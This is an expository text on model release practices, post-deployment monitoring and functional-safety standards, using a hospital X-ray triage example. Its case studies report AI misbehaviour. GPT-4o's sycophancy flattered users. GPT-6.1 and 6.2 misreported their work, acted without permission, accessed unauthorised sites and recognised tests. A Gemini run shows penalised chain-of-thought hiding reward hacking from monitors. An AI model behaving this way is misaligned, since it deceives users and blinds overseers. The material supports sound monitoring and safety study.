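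Canaries are much better at catching large failures than small ones. If the miss rate jumped to 10%, the company would probably know within a week. If the model flagged nothing at all, the company would notice on the first day.

Shadow running is much quicker for the smaller rise, because both versions score the same scans and all 200 hospitals can take part. Suppose the new version misses 1.5% of urgent scans that the old one caught, and catches 0.5% that the old one missed. A paired test with the same error rates needs about 1,200 urgent scans, which the hospitals take in nine days. The company should therefore compare accuracy with shadow running, then use a short canary to check that the new version works properly with the hospitals' software and staff.

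The team releasing an update has to choose how to divide scans between the old and new versions. If the new version handles all scans at 20 hospitals, differences between hospitals can be mistaken for differences between versions. If the team divides scans at random within each hospital, both versions feed the same queue, so extra false alarms from one version delay the scans that the other missed.

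Companies often expand a canary release in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini analysed this kind of cautious deployment for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021). They found the approach broadly sound in the right circumstances and derived how much confidence a period without accidents can justify.

A fault can stay hidden in one stage of a release and appear in the next, and this is more likely when the next stage is larger. If the fault affects each scan independently with the same probability, the chance of this happening is at most 25% when both stages have the same number of scans, however common the fault is. If the second stage has ten times as many scans, the chance can be as high as 72%. Going straight from 10% of hospitals to all of them is therefore a large step, even if the first stage showed no faults.

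### Gates and rollback

A release gate is a condition that a version must meet before it can move to the next stage. An automatic gate might block a version if its hash is wrong, if it takes more than ten seconds to score a scan, or if it misses more urgent test scans than the previous version. The clinical lead's approval is a human gate.

Automatic gates apply the same criteria to every release, even when a sales deadline is close. But they can check only what somebody thought to measure, and they can raise too many false alarms. If software tests the canary's miss rate every day and stops the release the first time the result is significant at the 5% level, it will stop far more than 5% of good versions. The company needs to either test once, on a fixed date, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

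To roll back to an earlier version, the company needs the old weights, the matching code and settings, and hospital software that can still run them. It should practise rolling back at a few sites, because an update that changes the format of stored scores could make the old version unusable.

Rolling back a model does not undo the decisions the new version has already made. If the new version left 40 urgent scans in the ordinary queue, they stay there until the company scores them again or a radiologist reaches them. The old version may also have become less safe. If a hospital replaced its scanners after the update, the old version may never have been tested on images from the new ones. In that case, reading scans in order of arrival could be safer than rolling back.

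### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company tested and why it released the update anyway.

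The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that guide a model's training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

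Before release, the update went through four kinds of check:

- **Automated tests** of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- **Expert testers** talked with the model. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress and not to block a release.
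- **An A/B test** gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. They seemed to like it.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the positive figures despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was in effect a canary release that measured the wrong thing. Running it for longer or with more users would not have helped, because people often like flattery. The test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were one of the new reward signals. If training pushed the model too far towards replies that users rated highly, those ratings would be unlikely to show it.

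The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough evidence of sycophancy to change the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The rollback worked well, but only after the update had reached every user. A slower release might have exposed far fewer people, but only if someone had been checking for sycophancy as well as user satisfaction.

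OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It added a sycophancy test, planned an optional trial stage for some releases, and concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. This is one company's account of its own mistake, but it is unusually specific, and most of the details do not flatter OpenAI.

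### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it had performed poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

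Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Its faults were related to its strengths, since a model that keeps working until it finishes a task is also more likely to go further than the user wanted. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

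OpenAI had already built stronger gates for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety Overview* for that model describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a simulation of how the model would behave on the company's own coding work. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation resembles shadow running, but OpenAI had to simulate the work because an agent's actions change what happens next.

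The decision on GPT-6.1 fits the promise OpenAI made after GPT-4o. The company had mostly just tracked deception before, but now deception could stop a launch. The decision was also much easier to reverse, since no customers had started using the model.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes from OpenAI's safety documentation that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This looks similar to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, though it may have been milder. Unless OpenAI publishes the pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 had to meet the same standard.

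Mowshowitz raises the more basic problem that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so similar scores might hide worse behaviour in real use. That would undermine any attempt to carry evidence from one version to the next, because such attempts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

Outside testers also found a fault in GPT-6.2 before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when the separate filtering software was switched off. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The two variants had the same underlying model but different safeguards, so test results for one would have been a misleading guide to the other. Variants with full production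 safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the fault was in one of several layers of protection.

OpenAI made the decision about GPT-6.1 by itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but argues that a private business should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Neither the AI Act nor the code of practice requires providers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to revising a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. That would give regulators more up-to-date information, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

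### Which release steps the standards require

Most of the techniques in this section are industry practice. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 covers releases in its clauses on validation, operation and changes. The text below describes how binding these clauses are.

| Step | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Review changes and their risks | Required ("shall") |
| Validate every new version before release, with documented limits for acceptable results | Required |
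| Keep technical documentation that reflects all versions | Required |
| Assess the cumulative effect of predetermined changes | Optional ("can") |
| Shadow running | Not mentioned |
| Canary release | Not mentioned |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Not mentioned |

The documented limits amount to a release gate, but the draft does not say how strict they must be or whether a person must approve the result. For withdrawal, the provider must correct faults, tell hospitals and other affected parties what it has done, and have a procedure for hospitals to suspend use after a serious incident. Article 20 of the AI Act also requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that does not comply. The provider could meet all of these duties by switching the model off, even if it could not restore an earlier version.

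The FDA, too, leaves the method to the company. A manufacturer can include a canary release in its modification protocol, and would then have to follow it for the changes the plan covers. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework comes closer to recommending rollback. One of its desired outcomes is that organisations have ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use.

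There is a good reason not to require a canary from every company. A system at a single site may have no traffic to divide, and the X-ray company would need 140 days to detect a rise that shadow running can find in nine. That reason doesn't apply to rollback, because almost any company that updates a model could keep the previous version ready and test that it still works. Under the draft, the X-ray company could send an update to all 200 hospitals on the same morning with no tested way to undo it.

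## Monitoring a model in use

A company can roll back a bad update only if someone notices the problem. A model can also get worse when the company has changed nothing, because hospitals buy new scanners and doctors change their views of what is urgent. The X-ray company therefore has to decide what to measure and keep measuring it after release.

### Four things to watch

Service health is whether the software is running, how fast it returns scores and how much memory it uses. The inputs are the incoming scans and their properties, such as brightness and scanner type. Performance is how often the model's answers are correct. Harm is a bad outcome for a patient, such as a collapsed lung that goes untreated for two days.

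Each of these can change without the others. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy can fall while processor and memory use stay normal. If a hospital's backlog doubles, harm can increase even if the model misses no more scans than before.

Software can measure service health and inputs within seconds. Performance can't be measured until the correct answers are known, and harm can't be measured until someone follows up the patients. Many monitoring methods therefore use the earlier measurements to estimate performance.

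### Covariate drift and concept drift

Let *x* be a scan and *y* its correct answer, urgent or routine. The probability of meeting a particular scan with a particular answer has two factors:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*) describes which scans arrive, and P(*y* | *x*) is the chance that a given scan is urgent. If P stands for the period when the company validated the model and Q for live use, the two kinds of drift are:

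- **Covariate drift:** Q(*x*) ≠ P(*x*), while Q(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*). Different scans arrive, but the same scan would still have the same answer.
- **Concept drift:** Q(*y* | *x*) ≠ P(*y* | *x*). The same scan now has a different answer, or a different chance of being urgent.

A model can face covariate drift from a new scanner that produces sharper images and, in the same month, concept drift from a new clinical guideline that makes a small collapsed lung urgent.

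Covariate drift is often harmless. If the hospitals begin to X-ray healthy job applicants, the share of clear scans rises, but the model may still catch as many of the urgent ones as before. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* that a monitor should raise an alarm only if the inputs have changed and the model performs worse on them. This is sensible but hard to do when nobody knows the correct answers yet.

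### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, compares live data with a reference set. An engineer divides a quantity, such as the model's score, into bins. If *e* is the share of reference cases in a bin and *a* is the share of live cases, then:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

The sum runs over all the bins. Suppose the X-ray company uses three bands of scores.

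| Score band | Reference share (*e*) | Live share (*a*) | (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

No term can be negative, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. By custom, many teams treat an index below 0.1 as stable. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, uses 0.2 as the standard industry alarm threshold. The company's index of 0.063 would not trigger an alarm at either level, although the high band has grown by half and contains 100,000 more scans a year.

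Pooling the hospitals makes the index even less sensitive. One hospital takes only 0.5% of all scans. If a fault there sent all its scans into the high band, the index for the whole network would be about 0.0001.

The company could calculate a separate index for each hospital, but small samples cause false alarms. For small changes, the index is roughly the chi-square statistic, a standard measure of the gap between observed and expected counts, divided by the number of live cases. If nothing has changed and the reference set is large, its average value is therefore about:

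(number of bins − 1) ÷ number of live cases

With ten bins and 50 cases, that is 0.18, which is already close to the alarm level. Singh tested this by drawing daily batches from a US census dataset for 30 simulated days, with no drift. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases, it raised one on about 12 days, and with 200, on fewer than two. An average hospital in the X-ray example takes about 14 scans a day, so it would need about two weeks to collect 200.

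A model can become less accurate while the index stays at zero. Suppose a new guideline reclassifies two findings that each appear on 1,000 scans a year. A finding the model always flags changes from urgent to routine, and one it never flags changes from routine to urgent. There are still 50,000 urgent scans a year, but the model now misses 2,000 of them instead of 1,000, which doubles its miss rate to 4%.

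Apart from sampling noise, the index stays at zero whether the company calculates it from image brightness, scores or the share of scans flagged, because the scans and their scores have not changed. No monitor that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can detect pure concept drift, whatever formula it uses.

### Late and missing correct answers

Concept drift is much easier to find when correct answers are available. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) divides detection methods into those that track errors and those that track data. Methods that track errors measure a fall in performance directly but need correct answers. Those that track data compare distributions instead, so they work without correct answers but may flag changes that don't affect performance.

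If radiologists have read every scan, the X-ray company can detect a doubled miss rate within a week. The 200 hospitals take about 960 urgent scans a week, so the model should miss about 19 at its usual rate and 38 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 30 misses would go off falsely about one week in 100 and catch the doubling more than nine times out of ten.

A single hospital has far fewer cases, so it would expect five misses a year at the old rate and ten at the new one. If it set the alarm at ten misses, it would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the change after a year.

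Late answers can also make the figures misleading, because a scan that the model misses waits longer for a radiologist. Suppose that by Friday the radiologists have read the whole priority queue but only half of the ordinary queue. Of every 100 urgent scans, they have found the 98 that the model flagged and one of the two that it missed, so the miss rate looks like 1 in 99, or about 1%, instead of 2%. If the true rate doubled to 4%, they would have found 96 flagged scans and two missed ones. The rate would then look like about 2%, and the company would think the model was performing normally.

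To avoid this, the company should calculate the miss rate only for scans old enough that radiologists have read all of them. In a hospital with a long backlog, that could delay the figure by a week or more.

Operators sometimes never learn whether a model's prediction was correct. A bank that blocks a payment may not find out whether it was fraudulent. If a sepsis model gives a correct warning and doctors treat the patient early, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues note that correct answers in healthcare are expensive to obtain and often need human work. Even a radiologist's reading is not fully independent of the model if the radiologist knows that the scan came from the priority queue.

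### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input is unlike the model's training data. For example, it might stop a knee scan before the chest model scores it. It can check one scan at a time, whereas the population stability index needs a batch of cases.

Because unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a fairly low false alarm rate can make most of the detector's alarms wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the million scans a year are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the others. It would catch 900 unfamiliar scans and reject about 50,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000, but the detector would probably also catch fewer unfamiliar scans.

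An unfamiliar scan is also not necessarily one that the model gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues try to detect harmful changes more directly, by looking for disagreement between models. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a model whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each case, instead of a single output.
2. They draw many sets of predictions from that range and record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model's normal answers. They repeat this on batches of familiar data to find out how much disagreement is usual.
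3. In live use, they raise an alarm if a new batch produces more disagreement than, for example, 95% of the familiar batches did.

The predictions should mostly agree on familiar cases and diverge where the training data gave little guidance. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on heart disease records, tissue images from different hospitals and records from internal medicine wards. They report that it raised few false alarms when a change was harmless and detected harmful changes at rates competitive with existing methods. Their mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change. The method would not detect the new guideline, because the same scans would produce the same disagreement.

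At the 95% setting, one batch in 20 raises an alarm even when nothing has changed. With daily batches, that is about 18 false alarms a year.

Singh's results for other common batch detectors varied widely. The experiment shifted people's ages in the census data by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. A classifier trained to tell old data from new did so on at most 46%. Maximum mean discrepancy, a more elaborate method that compares all the features together, detected almost nothing at its default settings. This is one dataset with an artificial change in one feature, so the ranking may not hold for X-rays. But the results do show that a detector can have few false alarms simply because it rarely raises any alarm.

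### Alarm fatigue

Suppose the X-ray company tests five measures at each of its 200 hospitals every day, for a total of 1,000 daily tests. If each test has a 1% false alarm rate, the engineers will investigate an average of ten false alarms a day. Singh describes the usual result, alarm fatigue, in which engineers begin to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day to 5%, the company would set the false alarm rate for each test at 0.005%. Only a large change would then raise an alarm. Singh also reports this trade-off, but the detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much it helps.

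The company could instead wait until a measure is abnormal on two days in a row. If the days were independent, this would reduce the ten false alarms a day to one every ten days, but delay each alarm by a day. The days are not quite independent, because a cold spell can bring in more patients with pneumonia all week.

Sorting alarms by the response they need also helps. For example, thirty missed scans in a week should lead to a phone call to the clinical lead, while a population stability index of 0.12 can go in a weekly report.

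### NIST AI 800-4

NIST surveyed the field in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. The survey drew on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report is mainly about generative AI, though most of it applies to other models as well.

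Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The last column applies them to the X-ray company.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The miss rate and signs of drift |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Response times at each hospital |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether radiologists have started ignoring the priority queue |
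| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to replace the model file |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Use on children's scans without validation |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Longer waits for patients with other conditions |

Harm to individual patients has no category of its own. It could fall under several of the six, and Rao and colleagues treat incident monitoring as a method that applies across them. A company that assigned one team to each category could therefore have nobody responsible for finding out which patients were harmed.

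The most basic gap the experts described was the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods. They also had trouble setting baselines and alarm thresholds, detecting drift, and getting reliable correct answers to check the model's outputs against. Incident reporting was also weak. AI incident databases each use their own criteria, and companies have little incentive to report their failures.

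Human factors seem neglected, since they took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues also list the problem of detecting deceptive behaviour, since a model might act differently when it recognises monitoring.

NIST AI 800-4 is a survey of what practitioners found difficult. It does not measure how common each problem is, set requirements, or recommend thresholds. The X-ray company therefore has to work out the right alarm level for a miss rate from the number of scans and the consequences of a miss.

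### What EN 18286 requires after release

Clause 9.4 of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 covers monitoring from the day a system goes on the market until nobody uses it any more. Under the draft, CEN-CENELEC require the provider to:

- plan and document its approach to monitoring, taking account of possible harm, foreseeable misuse, technical limits and other AI systems that interact with this one;
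- track whether its risk controls work, using both indicators and feedback, including feedback from the people affected;
- collect the necessary information from users, logs, regulators and complaints, as applicable;
- identify new risks and act on them.

The provider must also define, where applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. A breach can be a single event, several events in a given period, a gradual shift or a result outside a set tolerance. The X-ray company might count one death after a missed scan, 30 missed scans in a week, a miss rate that rises three months in a row, or a monthly miss rate above 2.5%.

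The draft contains no such numbers. If the company set the tolerance at 10%, it would still have defined a threshold, and an inspector who thought 10% was too high would have to rely on the requirements for risk management and accuracy. This flexibility is reasonable in a standard that covers everything from hiring software to medical devices, but it also lets a company follow clause 9.4 and still react far too late.

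The clause also addresses the fact that hospitals hold most of the information. The company knows its model's scores, but the patients' diagnoses are in hospital records. If a provider cannot detect failures without its deployers, it must put monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where this is necessary to reduce risk. It must also consider specifying the technical checks, tools and skills the hospital will need.

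Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions for use. The provider should ask for something specific, such as a monthly list of every scan that a radiologist judged urgent and the model did not flag, because "monitor performance regularly" would be almost useless as an instruction.

Some hospitals will not send the list. Suppose 160 hospitals report a miss rate of 1.5%, and the other 40, which are too short-staffed to report, have a rate of 4%. The true average is 2%, but the company would calculate 1.5%. The company should treat a missing report as a possible warning sign and call the hospital.

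### Reporting a serious incident

Clause 9.5 of the draft covers serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to someone's health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider has to investigate whether its system caused the incident. If it establishes a causal link, or considers one reasonably plausible, it has to report the incident to the authorities immediately, and at the latest within:

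- two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure;
- ten days if someone has died;
- 15 days in all other cases.

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider also needs a procedure for deployers to report incidents to it. The draft's list of deadlines does not specify when the deadlines start to run. Article 73 of the AI Act counts from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

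For medical devices, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 leaves most of this reporting to the EU's medical device rules, which also set deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. So the X-ray company would report a patient's death mainly under those rules.

The deadlines apply only after someone suspects the system, and with triage that may not happen. Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung dies after the scan has waited four days in the ordinary queue. The hospital may well blame a shortage of radiologists, and be partly right. The model did not give a wrong diagnosis, and without it the patient might have waited just as long. The AI Act's definition includes incidents that a system "indirectly" leads to, so the company should investigate. But it can do so only if the hospital checks whether the model flagged the scan and tells the company.

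A count of incident reports is therefore a poor estimate of harm. If the count falls from ten a year to two, the model may have improved, or the hospitals may have stopped reporting. But a single report can reveal a fault that summary statistics may miss, such as a model that misses collapsed lungs whenever the patient has a pacemaker.

### When there is no single correct answer

Suppose the company adds the language model that drafts radiology reports. Two radiologists can correctly describe the same scan in different words, so the software cannot grade a draft by comparing it with one correct text. The model may also produce a different draft from the same scan on another day.

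The company can solve part of the problem by breaking each draft into separate claims that are either true or false, such as "There is a collapsed lung on the left." A program can then compare these claims with the radiologist's final report and count omitted findings, invented findings and findings put on the wrong side. It is much harder to score whether the draft emphasized the most important finding enough.

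The company could also measure how much radiologists edit the drafts. Fewer edits could mean that the drafts have improved, or that busy radiologists have stopped checking them. Ratings are also hard to interpret. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. OpenAI had the opposite problem with GPT-4o, because users gave flattering responses good ratings.

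Another common method is to have a second language model judge the output of the first. The judge makes mistakes too, and the company has to correct for them. Suppose the judge flags 90% of the drafts that contain a serious error and 5% of those that do not. If the true error rate is *r*, the share of drafts that it flags is:

0.90 × *r* + 0.05 × (1 − *r*)

The judge flags 6.7% of drafts when the true error rate is 2%, and 8.4% when it is 4%. The doubling looks like a modest increase because most flags are false alarms in both cases. The company can recover the true rate by subtracting 5 percentage points from the share flagged and dividing by 0.85.

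This works only while the figures of 90% and 5% hold. To measure them, radiologists have to check a random sample of drafts, including ones the judge passed, and repeat this when either model changes. If both models tend to overlook the same small fractures, only the radiologists will find the problem.

### The Google training penalty

Developers of reasoning models can also monitor the chain of thought, the intermediate steps these models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* presents this text as a promising way to catch reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the intended task. In one example, a model was supposed to fix a code repository, and its chain of thought revealed a shortcut. People can instead check an agent's actions by hand, but this becomes impractical as the actions get more numerous and complex.

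A developer can damage this signal, even accidentally, by penalising what the model writes in its reasoning during training. The model can then avoid the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a training run with this kind of penalty. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

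The model was probably taking more shortcuts, and a perfect reader of its reasoning would have missed 364 of every 1,000 instead of 112. But a team that monitored only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was one small run, not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. But Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the most likely cause.

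The X-ray company could make a similar mistake without any language model. Suppose an engineer, to stop the drift alarms, adds a step that rescales each hospital's scores until their distribution matches the reference set's. The population stability index would then stay at zero, even if a broken scanner produced only blank grey images.

A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the figures it uses for monitoring out of the training target and testing the monitor with planted faults. Both steps have drawbacks. Rao and colleagues quote a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as using a slightly less capable model, to keep an agent's behaviour open to monitoring.

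### Which monitors can prevent harm

An urgent scan in the ordinary queue is a hazard, because it can lead to harm but has not done so yet. Whether a monitor can warn of it in time depends on how much data the monitor needs and how long the patient can wait.

| Monitor | Earliest alarm | Whom it can protect |
|---|---|---|
| Service health | Within seconds of an outage | Patients whose scans are waiting for a score |
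| Check on each scan | Before the hospital uses the score | The patient in the scan, and later ones |
| Drift in a batch of scans | The same day for the whole network, or about two weeks for one hospital | Mostly later patients |
| Performance against correct answers | After radiologists have read the scans | Later patients, and earlier ones whom the delay has not yet harmed |
| Incident reports | After a patient has come to harm | Later patients only |

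The new guideline is hard to detect with any of these, and the first three would not detect it at all. Checking the model against correct answers could detect it, but the company would need a week of scans and perhaps another five days for radiologists to read them. In those 12 days the model would miss about 33 more urgent scans than usual. Incident reports might follow weeks later, if anyone connected them with the model. Comparing versions, as in a canary release, would not help because the old version would be wrong in the same way.

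Two other measures would work sooner. One is for the hospital's software to raise an alarm about any scan that nobody has read after 12 hours, whatever its score. This would limit the delay from each miss if a radiologist was available to respond, though it would not reduce the number of misses. The hospital could also use the alarm without knowing the correct answer for each scan or why the model failed.

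The other measure is for the clinical lead to read new guidelines when medical societies publish them, which is usually before hospitals adopt them. The company could then work out which findings had changed status, test the model on old scans that show those findings, and warn all 200 hospitals before any patient was affected.

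## Functional-safety standards for learned components

A safety function keeps a system in a safe state, or returns it to one, when a particular danger arises. An example is an alarm for any scan left unread for 12 hours. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such functions working correctly. Its standards, some of which go back to the 1980s, set out how to build safety functions from hardware and hand-written software. Several committees are now trying to extend these standards to components that learn from data.

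### How the classical standards work

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. DO-178C covers software in aircraft and leaves the hazard analysis to companion documents. In all three fields, engineers find the hazards, grade them, write requirements they can trace to the code, and verify more rigorously where a failure would be worse.

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong and whom it could hurt. One common method, the hazard and operability study, takes each output of a system and considers what happens if it is missing, late or wrong. For the score that the X-ray model gives a scan, the results might look like this:

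| Deviation | Effect on patients |
|---|---|
| No score | An urgent scan stays in the ordinary queue |
| Late score | An urgent scan stays in the ordinary queue until the score arrives |
| Score too low | A radiologist reads an urgent scan late |
| Score too high | A false alarm delays other patients |
| Score attached to the wrong scan | One patient moves ahead without needing to, and another may wait too long |

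Engineers then give each safety function an integrity level, which sets how much rigour it requires based on how much harm a failure could do. Level A is the lowest grade in a car but the highest in an aircraft.

| Standard | Levels, lowest to highest | What sets the level | How the demands grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to 4 | The risk reduction needed | For a function in frequent use, from under one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to under one in 100 million |
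| ISO 26262 | ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability | Stricter methods of design and testing at each level |
| DO-178C | E to A | The effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it | From no objectives at E to 26 at D, 62 at C and 71 at A |

In ISO 26262, exposure is how often the dangerous situation arises, and controllability is how easily the driver or others can avoid the harm. The highest rating on all three factors gives ASIL D, and each step down on any factor lowers the result by one level. If the X-ray company borrowed this scheme, controllability would depend on how quickly each hospital reads its ordinary queue, so the same model could need different levels at different hospitals. (Medical software has its own standard, IEC 62304, which grades software from A to C by the injury it could contribute to.)

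An ordinary learned component can fall far short of these IEC 61508 levels. The X-ray model misses five urgent scans a year at an average hospital, or one every 1,750 hours, which is 57 times the maximum rate for SIL 1, the lowest level. To reach SIL 1, the model could miss only about one urgent scan in 2,850. By the rule of three, the company would need to test it on about 8,500 urgent scans without a miss to support that claim. The comparison is rough, because not every miss is dangerous and the target applies to a whole safety function, which can include other protections.

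Once the levels are set, engineers write safety requirements and break them down until each is small enough to program. At level C and above, DO-178C requires links between requirements and code in both directions, so a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and any piece of code to the requirement that justifies it.

Verification includes measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose the code contains the rule "if the image is a chest X-ray and the score passes the threshold, move the scan to the front." At level C, the tests must run every statement, so one scan that moves to the front is enough. Level B also requires a scan that does not move. Level A requires tests that show each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three scans: one that meets both conditions, one that meets only the first, and one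 that meets only the second.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The X-ray company can do the hazard analysis and the grading in the usual way, because neither depends on how the software works inside. It can also write a requirement for the model as a whole, such as flagging 98% of urgent scans. But it cannot break that requirement down into requirements for parts of the model, because all the weights together produce the score.

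Structural coverage also fails for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. One X-ray of a healthy chest would therefore satisfy the coverage measure for the whole network. In conventional software, coverage also helps engineers find code that no requirement calls for. If an X-ray model has learned to recognise portable machines, no coverage tool will find that unwanted ability, because it is spread through the same weights as the wanted ones.

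Learned components also blur the distinction between random and systematic failures. Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures, such as relays wearing out. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the product's design or manufacture and happens whenever the same conditions recur. Software faults are systematic, so engineers try to prevent them with careful methods, chosen according to the integrity level. A missed scan is also systematic, since the same version of the model will normally miss the same scan every time. But nobody can find the cause in the code and correct it, so the company has to treat the misses as if they were random and estimate their rate.

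The problem is less serious when people understand what the model represents. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, a learned model can be transparent and complete enough to meet functional safety requirements if a known scientific relationship connects its inputs and outputs, such as the one between the pressure and temperature of a gas. Compliance is hard to demonstrate if nobody has a scientific model of the behaviour, which is clearly the case for reading X-rays.

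### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

Mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 was the first attempt by ISO and IEC to fill this gap. As a technical report it contains no requirements, but its division of the subject has lasted. It distinguishes three uses of AI:

- **AI inside a safety function.** A camera system recognises a person near a robot arm and stops the arm.
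- **A conventional safety function around an AI-controlled system.** A learned controller moves the arm, and a light barrier cuts the power when anyone comes close.
- **AI used to develop a safety function.** A language model writes the light barrier's software, which engineers then check.

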